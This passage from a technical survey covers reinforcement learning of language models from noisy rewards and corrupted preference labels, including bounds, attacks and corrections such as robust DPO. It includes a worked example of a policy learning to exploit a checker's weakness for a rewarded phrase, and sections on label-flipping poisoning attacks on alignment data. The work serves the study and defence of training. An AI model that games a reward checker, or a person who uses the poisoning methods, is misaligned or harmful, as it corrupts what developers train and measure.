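The same rule holds when there are many kinds of correct and incorrect answers. The equation then gains a positive factor C, between 0 and 2, which is larger when the probability is concentrated on a few kinds of answer. When J is positive, the correct answer that was most common at the start eventually crowds out the other correct ones. Clipping, which limits how far one update can change a response's probability, doesn't affect the result to leading order when the steps are small.

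Their slogan for positive J is "rate, not fate", meaning that noisy training reaches the same endpoint as clean training but takes longer. They estimate that J = 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps, which is about right early in training, but the slowdown grows as the policy improves. At success rate p, the ratio of noisy to clean training speed is J√(p(1 − p))/√(μ(1 − μ)), the shrink factor from the previous theorem. If the checker rejects any correct answers, this ratio approaches zero as p approaches 1.

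Integrating the equation for the example prompt, from a starting success rate of 0.2, shows how much this matters:

| Target success rate | Training time with noisy rewards ÷ time with clean rewards |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2.3 |
| 99% | 4.7 |
| 99.9% | 14 |

In the long run, the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/t² with clean rewards but only 1/t with noisy ones, where t is training time. A developer who trains both policies for the same number of steps could easily mistake slower training for a lower endpoint.

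The stage of training also determines which kind of error is worse. A checker whose only errors are false negatives, with ρ− = 0.5, has the same J = 0.5 as one whose only errors are false positives, with ρ+ = 0.5. At a success rate of 0.2, the advantage gap is 1.67 with false negatives and 1.02 with false positives, so false positives slow learning more. At a success rate of 0.95, false negatives slow it more, with a gap of 1.00 compared with 3.20 for false positives. The order reverses because false positives create most of the random variation in rewards when most answers are wrong, and false negatives do when most are right.

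### Putting the penalty back

The paper by Rad and colleagues also contains a version with a KL penalty, and there noise does change the endpoint. The penalty adds a second term that pulls the policy back towards the reference policy's probability of a bad answer, b_ref:

db/dt = −η × J/√(μ(1 − μ)) × [b(1 − b)]² × C − β × b(1 − b) × [log(b/(1 − b)) − log(b_ref/(1 − b_ref))].

Training stops where the two terms cancel. In terms of the success rate, this happens when

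log-odds(p) − log-odds(p_ref) = (η/β) × C × p(1 − p) × J/√(μ(1 − μ)).

If J is positive, the policy settles above the reference success rate but below 1. It settles at the reference rate if J is zero and below it if J is negative. For the example prompt, with C = 1 and β = η, it settles at a success rate of 0.28 with clean rewards and 0.23 with noisy ones. Their own equation therefore implies, as Corollary 4.3 does, that noise lowers accuracy when there is a penalty.

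These numbers differ from 0.68 and 0.41 because of the extra factor C × p(1 − p). It arises because Rad and colleagues use two kinds of gradient. For the reward they use the ordinary gradient, and for the penalty they use the natural gradient, which rescales each step according to how much it changes the policy's probabilities. If both terms use the same kind, the extra factor disappears. With η = 1, the condition is then exactly the fixed-point equation of El Mansouri and colleagues:

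log-odds(p) − log-odds(p_ref) = J / (β√(μ(1 − μ))).

Rad and colleagues also state that the equilibrium is unique for every positive β, but their proof sketch shows only that one exists. With clean rewards, C = 1, η = 20β and a reference success rate of 1 in 3,000, their equation has equilibria at success rates near 0.0005, 0.09 and 0.72. A run that starts at the reference policy would stop at the lowest. A weak penalty can therefore leave a policy at a low success rate on a hard prompt even when the checker makes no mistakes.

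The recursion of El Mansouri and colleagues shows how the two conclusions meet as β shrinks. These are the endpoints for the example prompt, again starting from a success rate of 0.2:

| β | Clean rewards | Noisy rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At β = 0.5, the noise lowers the endpoint by 35 percentage points, and further training would not recover the loss. At β = 0.1, it lowers the endpoint by less than 0.01 percentage points. In the limit of no penalty, both runs end at 1 and differ only in speed, which is the case Rad and colleagues describe.

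The penalty also softens the collapse predicted for negative J. With ρ+ = 0.7 and ρ− = 0.8, J is −0.5, and at β = 1 the same recursion settles at a success rate of 0.08. This is below the reference policy's 0.20, but without the penalty the success rate would fall to zero.

Gupta and Joshi (2026) reconcile the two papers in much the same way in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty reward checkers. They point out that Rad and colleagues obtain full recovery only without a penalty, whereas El Mansouri and colleagues trained with one, and for a fixed number of passes through the data.

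Of these two differences, the limited training probably does more to explain the experiments. El Mansouri and colleagues used β = 0.01 and ten passes. At that β, their own theorem puts the noisy endpoint for the example prompt less than 10⁻⁴⁰ below 1. Even with their noisiest checker, for which J is only 0.1, it would be within a millionth of 1. A lower fixed point is therefore unlikely to explain any accuracy their noisy runs lost. It is more likely that those runs learned too slowly for the available steps. Other developers drop the penalty. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), for example, reports training on noisy rewards with a KL coefficient of zero, so Corollary 4.3 doesn't apply to those runs.

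### Errors that depend on the response

Both theories assume that all incorrect responses to a prompt have the same chance of earning a reward. But real checkers may have a weakness that only some responses trigger. Gupta and Joshi point out that a policy can learn to exploit such a weakness during training, whereas it cannot exploit random errors. They consider the lack of a theory for exploitable errors under GRPO-style training the largest gap in the field.

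A small example shows why the existing theorems don't apply here. Suppose the checker accepts 70% of correct answers, 10% of ordinary incorrect answers and 95% of incorrect answers that contain a certain phrase. The reference policy gives these three kinds of response with probabilities 0.20, 0.79 and 0.01. Because the phrase is rare, the overall false positive rate is only 0.11 and J is 0.59, which looks safe.

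The phrase still earns more reward than a correct answer. Under Dr.GRPO with β = 0.05, the optimal policy uses it 88% of the time and answers correctly 12% of the time, down from 20% before training. If the same average error rate had applied to all incorrect responses, the predicted success rate would be almost 100%. The claim in Proposition 4.4 that training with positive J always beats the reference policy therefore fails for errors of this kind.

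The example also shows that error rates can change during training even when the checker stays the same. As the policy shifts towards the phrase, the false positive rate rises from 0.11 to 0.95 and J falls from 0.59 to −0.25. A developer who measured J only once, on responses from the reference policy, would have found 0.59 and had no sign that it would later turn negative. The equation of Rad and colleagues allows J to vary over time but takes its path as given, so it can't predict that training itself will turn J negative.

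### Errors that repeat

The theories also assume that reward errors are independent across responses. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) calls this a strong assumption in its criticism of methods that correct noisy rewards. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, checker failures within groups of eight responses had an intraclass correlation of 0.53 (0 would mean no correlation), although differences in difficulty between prompts may explain part of that correlation.

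Errors that flip a whole group's rewards together can weaken GRPO's training signal less than independent errors do, provided that new flips occur each time the prompt returns. Suppose that, at each update, the checker has a 25% chance of flipping every reward in a group. A flip reverses all the advantages but leaves the standard deviation unchanged. At a success rate of 0.2, the average advantage gap between correct and incorrect answers is 1.25, compared with 1.05 if the checker flips each reward separately at the same rate.

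A wrong answer key, by contrast, produces the same error every time. If the key lists 29 for the February question, the checker rejects every correct response, so ρ− is 1 and J cannot be above zero on that prompt. More training doesn't average this error out, even if the rest of the data is clean. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides such labels into inactive and active. A label is inactive if the policy never produces the wrong answer in the key. All its responses then earn 0, so the prompt wastes computation but teaches nothing false. If the policy sometimes produces that answer, the label is active, and training reinforces the mistake.

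Taken one prompt at a time, the theories predict that the policy makes no progress on a prompt with an inactive label and gets worse on one with an active label. But a language model uses the same parameters for all prompts, so what it learns from correctly labelled prompts can help with the mislabelled ones. Yang and colleagues prove that, early in training, correct answers on mislabelled prompts still gain ground on the wrong answers in the key if the share of mislabelled prompts is below

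γG_c / (γG_c + G_n).

Here G_c and G_n are the average sizes of the advantages on correctly labelled and mislabelled prompts, and γ measures how much learning on the correctly labelled prompts helps on the mislabelled ones. If G_c and G_n are equal and γ is 0.5, the threshold is one third. The proof assumes that the policy initially assigns the correct answer a higher probability than the one in the key, and that each prompt gets enough sampled responses.

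A model with four billion parameters, trained on data in which half the labels were wrong, at first improved together on correctly labelled and mislabelled prompts. Later, its accuracy on the correctly labelled prompts kept improving while its accuracy on the mislabelled ones fell behind. A short run could therefore make wrong answer keys look harmless, whereas with independent random errors and no penalty, a short run makes the damage look worse than it is.

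## Theory: what a limited number of adversarial flips can cost

Suppose judges compare each of 50 candidate responses with the same baseline response, equally often, so that each candidate accounts for 2% of the labels. One poor candidate has a true win rate of 25%. If 1% of all labels flip at random, its recorded win rate rises to 25.5%. If an attacker instead chooses which 1% to flip, they can flip only this candidate's losses. Those flips change half of its labels and raise its recorded win rate to 75%.

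Collecting a hundred times as many labels would not help if the attacker could still flip 1% of them. The sampling error would shrink, but the candidate would still appear to win 75% of the time. If the flips were random and occurred at a rate below one half, enough labels would reveal which candidate is best, but adversarial flips need not cancel out. The harm they do depends mainly on how thinly the data are spread and on whether the number of labels the attacker can flip grows with the dataset.

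### A loss that no method can avoid

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, proved a lower bound for policies that learn from a fixed dataset of numerical rewards. Each record holds a state, an action, the reward and the next state, and an attacker may inspect the data and replace any share ε of the records. In the worst case, every method falls short of the best policy by at least the order of

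d × H × ε,

where d is the number of features that describe a state and action, and H is the number of steps in an episode.

As in the example above, the proof concentrates the attack on one state–action pair. If each of d pairs has its own feature, at least one pair appears in at most 1/d of the records. By using the whole corruption budget on that pair, the attacker can shift its average recorded reward by dε. Suppose another action has a reward halfway between the recorded average and what that average would have been before such an attack. The learner cannot tell whether the records were altered, and a wrong assumption either way loses it dε/2 per step. The argument holds even if the attacker changes only rewards and knows only how often each action appears.

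The same reasoning applies to the 50 candidates. The suspicious candidate's recorded win rate of 75% could be honest, or the attack could have raised it from 25%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these rates correspond to rewards of +1.10 and −1.10 relative to the baseline. Suppose the best alternative is a response known to tie with the baseline. Then, regardless of the number of labels, choosing the suspicious candidate loses 1.10 if its labels were altered, and choosing the alternative loses 1.10 if they were honest.

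The factor d distinguishes this problem from ordinary robust statistics, where good methods can estimate a mean from partly corrupted data with an error that does not grow with the number of dimensions. Here the data are divided among d separate estimates, and the attacker can target any of them. Once d reaches 1/ε, which is 100 actions at ε = 0.01, the attacker can rewrite every record of some action, so no worst-case guarantee is possible.

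Zhang and colleagues also give a method that nearly matches the lower bound when the data have full coverage, meaning that they vary by at least some amount ξ in every direction of the feature space. As the dataset grows, the bound on its shortfall approaches the order of

(σ + H)H²ε/ξ,

where σ measures the noise in the rewards. Since ξ cannot exceed 1/d, this limit is at least proportional to d. Clean data would let the shortfall go to zero.

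### Why the defender needs to know the budget

The method just described does not require the value of ε when the data have full coverage. Zhang and colleagues prove that, without full coverage, no method can do well on both clean and corrupted data unless the user specifies which kind it is using.

Their proof uses only two actions. Suppose action A makes up 5% of the records, all with a recorded reward of 1, and action B makes up the other 95%, with an average reward of 0.5. If the data are clean, A is better by 0.5. But an attacker who can change 5% of the records could have changed every reward for A from 0 to 1, in which case B is better by 0.5. The dataset is the same in both cases. A method that finds the best policy on clean data must choose A, so it loses 0.5 if the data are corrupted. A method that assumes 5% corruption can choose B, but it then loses 0.5 if the data are clean.

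A learner that can still act can limit the damage by trying A and B equally often. A then makes up half of the new records, so an attacker who can flip 5% of the labels can shift A's average by at most 0.1. Offline learning is harder because the dataset is fixed and the learner cannot collect new records.

### From rewards to comparisons

Mandal and colleagues extend these guarantees to comparisons of trajectories in three steps.

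The algorithm first rescales and filters the trajectories' features, because an attacker may have altered the trajectories as well as the labels. It then fits the reward model to only part of the data. Assuming that a share ε of the comparisons is corrupted, it keeps the 1 − ε share whose labels are most probable under the model and drops the rest. Choosing the comparisons and fitting the rewards together is hard, so the algorithm alternates between the two. This trimming also discards honest labels that are improbable under the model.

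They then build a confidence set of every reward function that explains the data almost as well as the fitted one. The allowed gap in fit grows with ε to account for what the attacker might have done. Finally, they choose the policy with the highest worst-case value over this set, a principle known as pessimism.

In the example with 50 candidates, suppose the reward of the alternative that seems to tie with the baseline were not known but estimated from 30% of the comparisons. A budget of 1% could then have moved its win rate by only 3.3 percentage points, so its reward is at least about −0.13. The suspicious candidate's reward could be as low as −1.10. A pessimistic method therefore selects the alternative. This guarantees a result close to the best response that the data cover well, but it passes up a better response that has little evidence.

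The guarantee weakens as the coverage assumption is relaxed. In the table, α and ν measure how poorly the data cover the target policy, with larger values meaning worse coverage:

| What the data must cover | Bound on the shortfall, up to constants and logarithms | Effect of a 16-fold cut in a small ε |
|---|---|---|
| Every feature direction, by at least ξ | (H³ + √(Hd)) × ε^(1−o(1)) / ξ | Falls about 16-fold |
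| Every direction in which the target policy varies, within a ratio α | H²d√(αε) + H^(5/4) d^(3/4) (αε)^(1/4) | Falls about 2-fold |
| The same, plus the target policy's average features, within a ratio ν | νH²d^(3/2)√ε | Falls 4-fold |

The o(1) term in the top row goes to zero as ε does, so that bound is almost proportional to ε, like the lower bound of Zhang and colleagues. It applies only if ξ is at least 5ε. All three bounds also require enough data for corruption to outweigh sampling error, so the number of comparisons must grow at least as fast as 1/ε².

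The fourth root in the middle row comes from how the algorithm searches the confidence set for the worst-case reward function. It uses an existing robust method that returns only a policy and an estimate of its value, so it has to estimate slopes from small differences between these estimates, which magnifies their errors. For the bottom row, Mandal and colleagues built a method that returns the slope directly. Zhang and colleagues also obtain √ε without full coverage and leave open whether a better method could reach ε.

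These bounds are more useful for showing how the lost reward scales than for estimating how large it is. With ten steps, ten features and every constant set to one, the bound in the bottom row exceeds the largest possible total reward unless ε is below about 1 in 10,000. The proofs also assume that rewards and transitions are linear in known features. Mandal and colleagues tested the approach only in preliminary simulations of a grid world.

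The same rates hold when several agents interact and each comparison has one label per agent. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) bounds the sum of what each agent could gain by changing only its own policy. With n agents, the bound is of order nε^(1−o(1)) under full coverage and n√ε if the data cover only one equilibrium and each agent's deviations from it. Finding such an equilibrium can require impractical amounts of computation, so the paper also gives a faster algorithm for a weaker kind of equilibrium, again with an error of order √ε.

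### How many labels it takes to reach a chosen target

The bounds so far limit the damage that a given number of flips can do. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2026) instead considers the fewest flips needed to do a given amount of damage, when an annotator can change labels but not prompts or responses.

The analysis covers a reward model that is linear in n fixed features and fitted to N pairs. The labels affect the fit only through n sums, one per feature. Each sum weights every label by the difference between the two responses in that feature. Two sets of flips that change these sums by the same amounts therefore produce the same reward model. When N is much larger than n, many sets of flips are equivalent, and the smallest can contain far fewer flips than the most obvious one.

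To turn this into bounds, write down the change in each pair's win probability that a known attack would make, and remove the part of this list that leaves all n sums unchanged. Call the remainder δ, with one entry δ_i per pair. The smallest expected number of flips is at least

Σδ_i² / max|δ_i|,

and at most Σ|δ_i|, provided that adding δ keeps every probability between 0 and 1. If δ is 0.02 on each of 10,000 pairs, both formulas give 200 flips. They diverge when δ is uneven, and in simulations with random features they differed by a factor of about three to four.

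This theory assumes the attacker can set win probabilities exactly, which real labels only approximate. Kusaka and colleagues therefore also trained language models with DPO, updating the whole model and not just a linear layer. They started from an existing attack that flips 5% of labels to encourage long responses. That attack increased average response length by 25% to 163%, depending on the model and dataset. Their method needed 20% to 30% fewer flips than the original attack on a dataset of about 161,000 pairs, and 8% to 13% fewer on one of about 74,000. It saved no flips on a dataset with fewer training pairs than the models had features. On the largest dataset, responses also lengthened less than under the original attack, so part of the saving came from a weaker effect.

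The effect of adding features depends on the attacker's goal. Kusaka and colleagues prove that adding features never reduces the number of flips needed to reach a given target and may increase it, because reproducing an entire reward function means matching one sum per feature. In the lower bound of Zhang and colleagues, more features allow more harm, because an attacker who only wants to do damage can choose a single poorly covered direction, and more features offer more of those.

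Attackers can also add comparisons. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) bounds how many additions bring the trained policy within a chosen distance of a target policy. For RLHF without a KL penalty, the number depends on the number of state–action pairs and on the size and coverage of the existing data. With a penalty, the KL weight β and the gap between the target and the reference policy replace the number of state–action pairs. For DPO, the bounds depend on the size of the existing dataset and the squared lengths of the two policies' parameter vectors. The results suggest that when the target is far from the reference policy, DPO stays closer to the reference policy than RLHF does.

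These results let the attacker design each added pair, so they are not bounds on flips. An added comparison can be weaker than a flip, because it leaves the honest label in place. For example, in DPO, when the policy favours neither response, flipping a label changes the total gradient as much as adding two copies of the pair with the label reversed.

### Labelers with their own aims

A labeler who means no harm may still misreport preferences to pull the policy towards their own taste. A guarantee against any K flips covers up to K such labels, but the usual way of combining labels gives labelers a reason to exaggerate.

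Suppose ten labelers judge the same pair equally often. Nine of them choose response A 60% of the time, and the tenth would honestly choose it 40% of the time. The combined win rate for A is then 58%. If the tenth labeler always chooses B instead, the combined rate falls to 54%, which is closer to that labeler's honest 40%. Taking the median of the ten labelers' win rates gives 60% in both cases. This removes the incentive to misreport, but the tenth labeler's honest opinion no longer affects the result.

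### Trimming the labels that could do most harm

In their paper on label-flip attacks, Yang and colleagues develop a defence for log-linear policies, whose log-probabilities are linear in fixed features apart from a normalising term. Let v be the features of the preferred response minus those of the other, and let p be the probability that the policy's implicit rewards give to the clean label. The gradient of the DPO loss on this pair is

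−β(1 − p)v with the clean label, and βpv with the flipped one.

A flip adds the same vector, βv, to the gradient at every stage of training, whatever p is. With β = 1, for example, it changes the gradient from −0.2v to 0.8v when p is 0.8, and from −0.5v to 0.5v when p is 0.5.

The length of this vector, β‖v‖, also stays the same if someone swaps the two responses, so a defender who doesn't know which labels are false can still calculate how much harm flipping each one could do. Trim-K removes the K pairs with the highest β‖v‖ and trains DPO on the rest. Soft-Trim-K keeps every pair but gives those K smaller weights, with the least weight on the pairs where β‖v‖ is highest.

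Let s_1 ≥ s_2 ≥ … ≥ s_N be the scores in descending order. For any attack with at most K flips, the average gradient under Trim-K differs from that of DPO on the full clean data by at most

(K s_(K+1) + s_1 + … + s_K)/N + K s_(K+1)/(N − K).

The part divided by N bounds the bias from discarding pairs, which remains even if every label is clean. The part divided by N − K bounds the effect of flips that remain after trimming. Dividing the whole bound by the minimum curvature of the loss gives a limit on how far the final parameters can be from those trained on clean labels, however long training lasts. This step assumes training stays within a bounded region.

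The formula does not prove that trimming is better than doing nothing. By the same reasoning, K flips shift the gradient of ordinary DPO by at most (s_1 + … + s_K)/N, which is never more than the bound for Trim-K. Suppose K is 30% of the pairs, and the scores are 1 for the top 30% and 0.2 for the rest. An attack can then shift the gradient of ordinary DPO by up to 0.3. After trimming, surviving flips can shift it by at most 0.086, but the limit on the bias adds 0.36. Trimming has the better guarantee only if the actual bias is about 0.21 or less, which happens when the average gradient of the discarded pairs is similar to that of the others.

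Yang and colleagues tested the methods on 160,000 comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset drawn from Reddit, and flipped 30% of the labels in three ways. Some runs flipped random labels and others flipped those with the highest scores. A targeted attack chose flips that pushed the policy away from the reference policy in the direction opposite to clean training. The table gives the KL divergence of each policy from the clean-trained policy, measured on sets of 100 candidate responses, so lower is closer:

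| Method | Clean labels | Random flips | Highest-score flips | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with an extra penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Trim-K with an extra penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Correction for random flips | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |

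The column for clean labels assumes that the defender knows there are no flips and sets K to zero. The extra penalty discourages parameters far from those of the reference policy.

Under ordinary DPO, the targeted flips moved the policy seven times as far as the same number of random flips. Trim-K did best against the highest-score attack, but that attack flips exactly the pairs that Trim-K removes. The targeted attack placed only 42% of its flips among those pairs, and against it Trim-K ended up further from the clean-trained policy than ordinary DPO did. Most of the improvement against the targeted attack came from the extra penalty, which cut the distance from 0.289 to 0.130. Trimming then lowered it only to 0.118.

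Chowdhury and colleagues' correction for random flips did best on the random noise it was designed for and worst under the targeted attack. It rescales the loss, which multiplies the gradient shift from each flip by 1/(1 − 2ε), or 2.5 at a flip rate ε of 0.3. The correction cancels the average effect of random flips, but not necessarily the effect of flips chosen by an attacker.

The extra penalty is also a disadvantage when attacks are small. On samples of 6,000 pairs from each of three datasets, the penalised methods ended up further from the clean-trained policy than ordinary DPO when the targeted attack flipped 5% of labels, but closer when it flipped 20% or 30%. Guessing K too high does similar harm. With clean labels and K set to 30% of the data, Trim-K moved the policy by 0.018 and Soft-Trim-K by 0.007.

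These distances do not measure the quality of the responses, and the theory depends on fixed features. If training changes the features, as fine-tuning a whole language model does, the shift a flip causes also changes, and scores computed before training may no longer identify the most dangerous labels.

### A fixed number of flips during online learning

Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, study an online learner, which keeps collecting comparisons as its policy improves. In each of T episodes, the learner receives one label comparing its latest trajectory with a fixed reference trajectory. An attacker sees each true label and may flip up to C labels in total.

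The learner tries to raise the average reward of the worst share α of its trajectories, a measure called conditional value at risk. With α = 1 this is the ordinary average. Ni and Lai measure regret, the total shortfall from the best policy over all the episodes. When the learner knows how its actions change the state, the regret is at most of order

(d/κ)√(T/α) + dC/(κα),

ignoring logarithms and smaller terms. Here κ is the smallest slope of the curve that converts reward gaps into win probabilities. A small κ means that even large differences in reward barely affect the labels.

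If C is fixed, the average regret per episode goes to zero as T grows, so the attacker only delays learning. If the attacker can flip a constant share ε of the labels, C equals εT, and the average regret is bounded only by a term of order dε/(κα). This term depends on the dimension and the corrupted share in the same way as the unavoidable loss in offline learning, but it is an upper bound, so it does not prove that such a loss must occur here.

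Flips do more harm when the objective emphasizes rare bad outcomes, because the attacker can target the few trajectories that determine the result. At α = 0.2, the corruption term is five times as large as at α = 1, while the term for ordinary sampling error is only √5 (about 2.2) times as large.

The algorithm limits each flip's influence before it receives the label. It calculates its uncertainty about the new trajectory's features and, if that exceeds a threshold, reduces the weight of the comparison in proportion. A single false label about unfamiliar behaviour therefore cannot dominate the estimate. The confidence set is also wide enough to allow for C flips, so the algorithm needs an upper bound on C in advance.

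Ni and Lai tested this on a two-step problem with nine possible choices, 6,000 episodes, 20 flips and α = 0.2. With known transitions, average regret was 2,603 to 2,700 across four kinds of attack. A version that allowed for corruption but weighted all comparisons equally averaged 5,367 to 5,505.

A third version, which did not account for corruption, sometimes had lower regret than the other two. Its smaller confidence sets let it settle on a policy sooner. But those sets excluded the true rewards in two of ten runs with 60 flips, and in all ten with 80 flips.

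## Theory: how corrections recover the clean objective

Defences against an attacker limit the influence of any single label. If labels are instead flipped at random and the developer knows the flip rate, a correction can cancel the average effect of the flips without identifying which labels are false. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) derived this correction for ordinary classification. Several corrections for preference labels and yes-or-no rewards are special cases of its method.

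### A loss that is right on average

Suppose the clean loss is L(A) when the true label is A, and L(B) when it is B. Training sees only the recorded label, so let the corrected loss be a when the record shows A and b when it shows B. With a flip rate of ε, the corrected loss equals the clean loss on average if

(1 − ε)a + εb = L(A) and εa + (1 − ε)b = L(B).

Solving these two equations gives

a = [(1 − ε)L(A) − εL(B)] / (1 − 2ε),

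and b is the same with A and B exchanged.

In the February example, if a policy's implicit rewards give "28" a 0.88 chance of beating "29", the DPO loss is 0.127 for the label "28" and 2.127 for the label "29". At ε = 0.2, the corrected losses are −0.540 and 2.794. If the true label is "28", the recorded label is "28" 80% of the time, so the average corrected loss is 0.8 × (−0.540) + 0.2 × 2.794 = 0.127, the same as with clean labels. The correction gives the right average even though it moves each individual loss further from the clean value.

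### Robust DPO and label smoothing

Chowdhury and colleagues apply this formula to DPO and call the result robust DPO (rDPO). If p is the probability that the policy's implicit rewards give to the recorded choice, the loss is

[−(1 − ε) log p + ε log(1 − p)] / (1 − 2ε).

An older remedy, conservative DPO (cDPO), looks almost the same. Mitchell proposed it in *A note on DPO with noisy preferences and relationship to IPO* (2023). It is a form of label smoothing, which replaces a certain label with a slightly uncertain one:

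−(1 − ε) log p − ε log(1 − p).

Apart from the constant 1 − 2ε, the two losses differ only in the sign of the second term, but they have opposite effects. Suppose "28" wins a share q of the recorded comparisons. With unlimited labels, DPO fits a win rate of q, robust DPO fits (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε), and smoothing fits ε + (1 − 2ε)q. Robust DPO therefore undoes the flips, whereas smoothing has the same effect as a second round of flips. For a true reward gap of 2 and ε = 0.2, q is 0.73 and the results are:

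| Training | Fitted win rate | Inferred gap | Probability of "28" at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on clean labels | 0.88 | 2.00 | 0.83 |
| DPO | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| cDPO | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Robust DPO | 0.88 | 2.00 | 0.83 |

Robust DPO also corrects rankings that random label flips change. In the earlier example with four responses and only three compared pairs, flips moved the second-best response to the top. The corrected loss recovers all four rewards because it restores every reward gap to its true size.

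Chowdhury and colleagues also consider the loss −log[(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)], which is FA-DPO's loss with the same flip rate for every pair. They reject it as biased because its average value differs from that of the clean loss. But with unlimited labels, minimizing it still gives the correct p. At the minimum, the predicted frequency of recorded choices, including flips, equals q, so p is again (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε). A developer can therefore recover the correct p either by removing the noise from the loss or by adding it to the prediction.

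The table shows no benefit from smoothing because it assumes many labels per pair. In practice most pairs have one label, which a large model can memorise. The strength of each update is 1 − p in DPO, 1 − p − ε in cDPO, and 1 − p + ε/(1 − 2ε) in robust DPO. At ε = 0.2, the cDPO update falls to zero when p reaches 0.8, which limits how far one false label can move the policy. The robust DPO update stays above 0.33 even when p is almost 1, and the loss keeps falling without limit as the gap grows. The proofs exclude this case by bounding the policy's parameters, but a training run has to rely on early stopping or some other restraint.

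Overestimating the flip rate can also do more harm than underestimating it. If the true rate is 0.2 and the developer assumes 0.1, robust DPO corrects only part of the shrinkage and fits a win rate of 0.79 instead of 0.88. If the developer assumes 0.3, the formula gives a target win rate of 1.07, which no finite solution can fit, so the gap keeps growing throughout training. In this example, that happens at any assumed rate above 0.27.

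### What the guarantee costs in data

For log-linear policies, Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the average reward of robust DPO falls short of the best policy's by at most the order of

√κ / (γβ(1 − 2ε)) × √(d/n).

Here n is the number of comparisons, d is the number of parameters, and κ is larger when the reference policy's responses cover the features poorly. The constant γ is the smallest slope of the logistic curve over the possible reward gaps. Setting ε to zero gives a bound for ordinary DPO on clean labels, which the paper describes as the first such bound.

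Flipped labels therefore multiply the bound by 1/(1 − 2ε), and matching the guarantee for clean labels takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons, as in Zhang and Ying's voting algorithm.

The guarantee assumes that the developer knows ε and that the comparisons cover every feature direction. If coverage is weaker, the guarantee has an extra term that shrinks only as n^(−1/4). For neural networks, the paper's bound on the parameter error includes a term that more data does not remove.

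### Robust DPO in experiments

Chowdhury and colleagues tested the method on a task with a known reward. GPT-2 Large, a small language model, continued the openings of film reviews, and a sentiment classifier scored how positive the results were. The researchers kept only pairs with a clear difference in score, trained on 10,000 of them and flipped labels at a rate of 0.4. They tested both DPO and the two-stage pipeline, with PPO as the reinforcement-learning algorithm. The table gives the average true reward at the end of training:

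| Pipeline | Clean labels | Flipped, no correction | Flipped, smoothing | Flipped, unbiased loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Reward model and PPO | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

With DPO, the order matches the theory. In the two-stage pipeline, however, smoothing helped, although it should shrink the reward gaps further. A smaller spread of scores may have made PPO more stable, but the experiment can't show this. Each DPO run and each reward model trained on 16 pairs per step for 1,000 steps, so the average pair came up only 1.6 times. This left little chance to memorise labels, which is good for robust DPO.

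A second test used Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues, whose true flip rate is unknown. The researchers tried rates from 0.1 to 0.4 and got the best accuracy at 0.1. They also measured how much training raised the win rate against the dataset's preferred responses, with another language model as judge. For Llama-2-7B, the improvement was 51.2% with robust DPO, 45.8% with DPO and 39.2% with smoothing. The order was the same for GPT-2 Large, at 24.3%, 22.2% and 18.3%. The comparison is slightly unfair to smoothing, which used the setting that worked best for robust DPO. The best setting of 0.1 is also weak evidence that 10% of the labels are false, because the correction enlarges reward gaps, which can help for other reasons.

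### Correcting yes-or-no rewards

For rewards, the same reasoning requires a correct response to earn 1 on average and an incorrect one to earn 0. The corrected reward of El Mansouri and colleagues achieves this:

corrected reward = (recorded reward − ρ+) / J.

For the earlier checker, with ρ+ = 0.2, ρ− = 0.3 and J = 0.5, the corrected reward is 1.6 for an accepted response and −0.4 for a rejected one. The checker accepts 70% of correct responses, so their average reward is 0.7 × 1.6 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 1. It accepts 20% of incorrect responses, so their average reward is 0.2 × 1.6 − 0.8 × 0.4 = 0. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* had already used corrected rewards of this kind in other reinforcement-learning tasks. It estimates a confusion matrix, which gives how often each true reward is recorded as each possible value.

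In GRPO, this correction has no effect by itself, because the normalisation cancels any shift or rescaling of the rewards. At a success rate of 0.2, the recorded rewards have a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.458, so an accepted response has an advantage of (1 − 0.3)/0.458 = 1.53. The corrected rewards have a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.917, so the same response has an advantage of (1.6 − 0.2)/0.917, which is also 1.53.

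El Mansouri and colleagues trained this version. With one reward model, its accuracy was 3.7 points lower than without correction, and with another it was 0.8 points higher. They interpret the drop as evidence that the correction needs a further step. But by their own argument, the corrected and uncorrected runs have identical advantages, so the drop is more likely due to variation between runs.

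The further step is to divide by the standard deviation that clean rewards would have had. Its square can be estimated as

variance of corrected rewards − [m ρ−(1 − ρ−) + (1 − m) ρ+(1 − ρ+)] / J²,

where m is the group's mean corrected reward. The part after the minus sign is the variance that comes from the checker's randomness. In the example, the estimate is 0.84 − 0.68 = 0.16, which is the clean variance of 0.2 × 0.8. The standard deviation is then 0.4, and the average advantage gap between correct and incorrect responses returns from 1.09 to its clean value of 2.5.

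This works for large groups, but estimates from small groups are erratic. In a group of eight with one accepted response, the estimate is −0.11, and with this checker about one group in five has one accepted response. El Mansouri and colleagues replace estimates that are too low with a small positive floor, which then determines the size of the update. With a floor of 0.01, for example, the accepted response would have an advantage of 17.5, compared with about 2.6 in ordinary GRPO.

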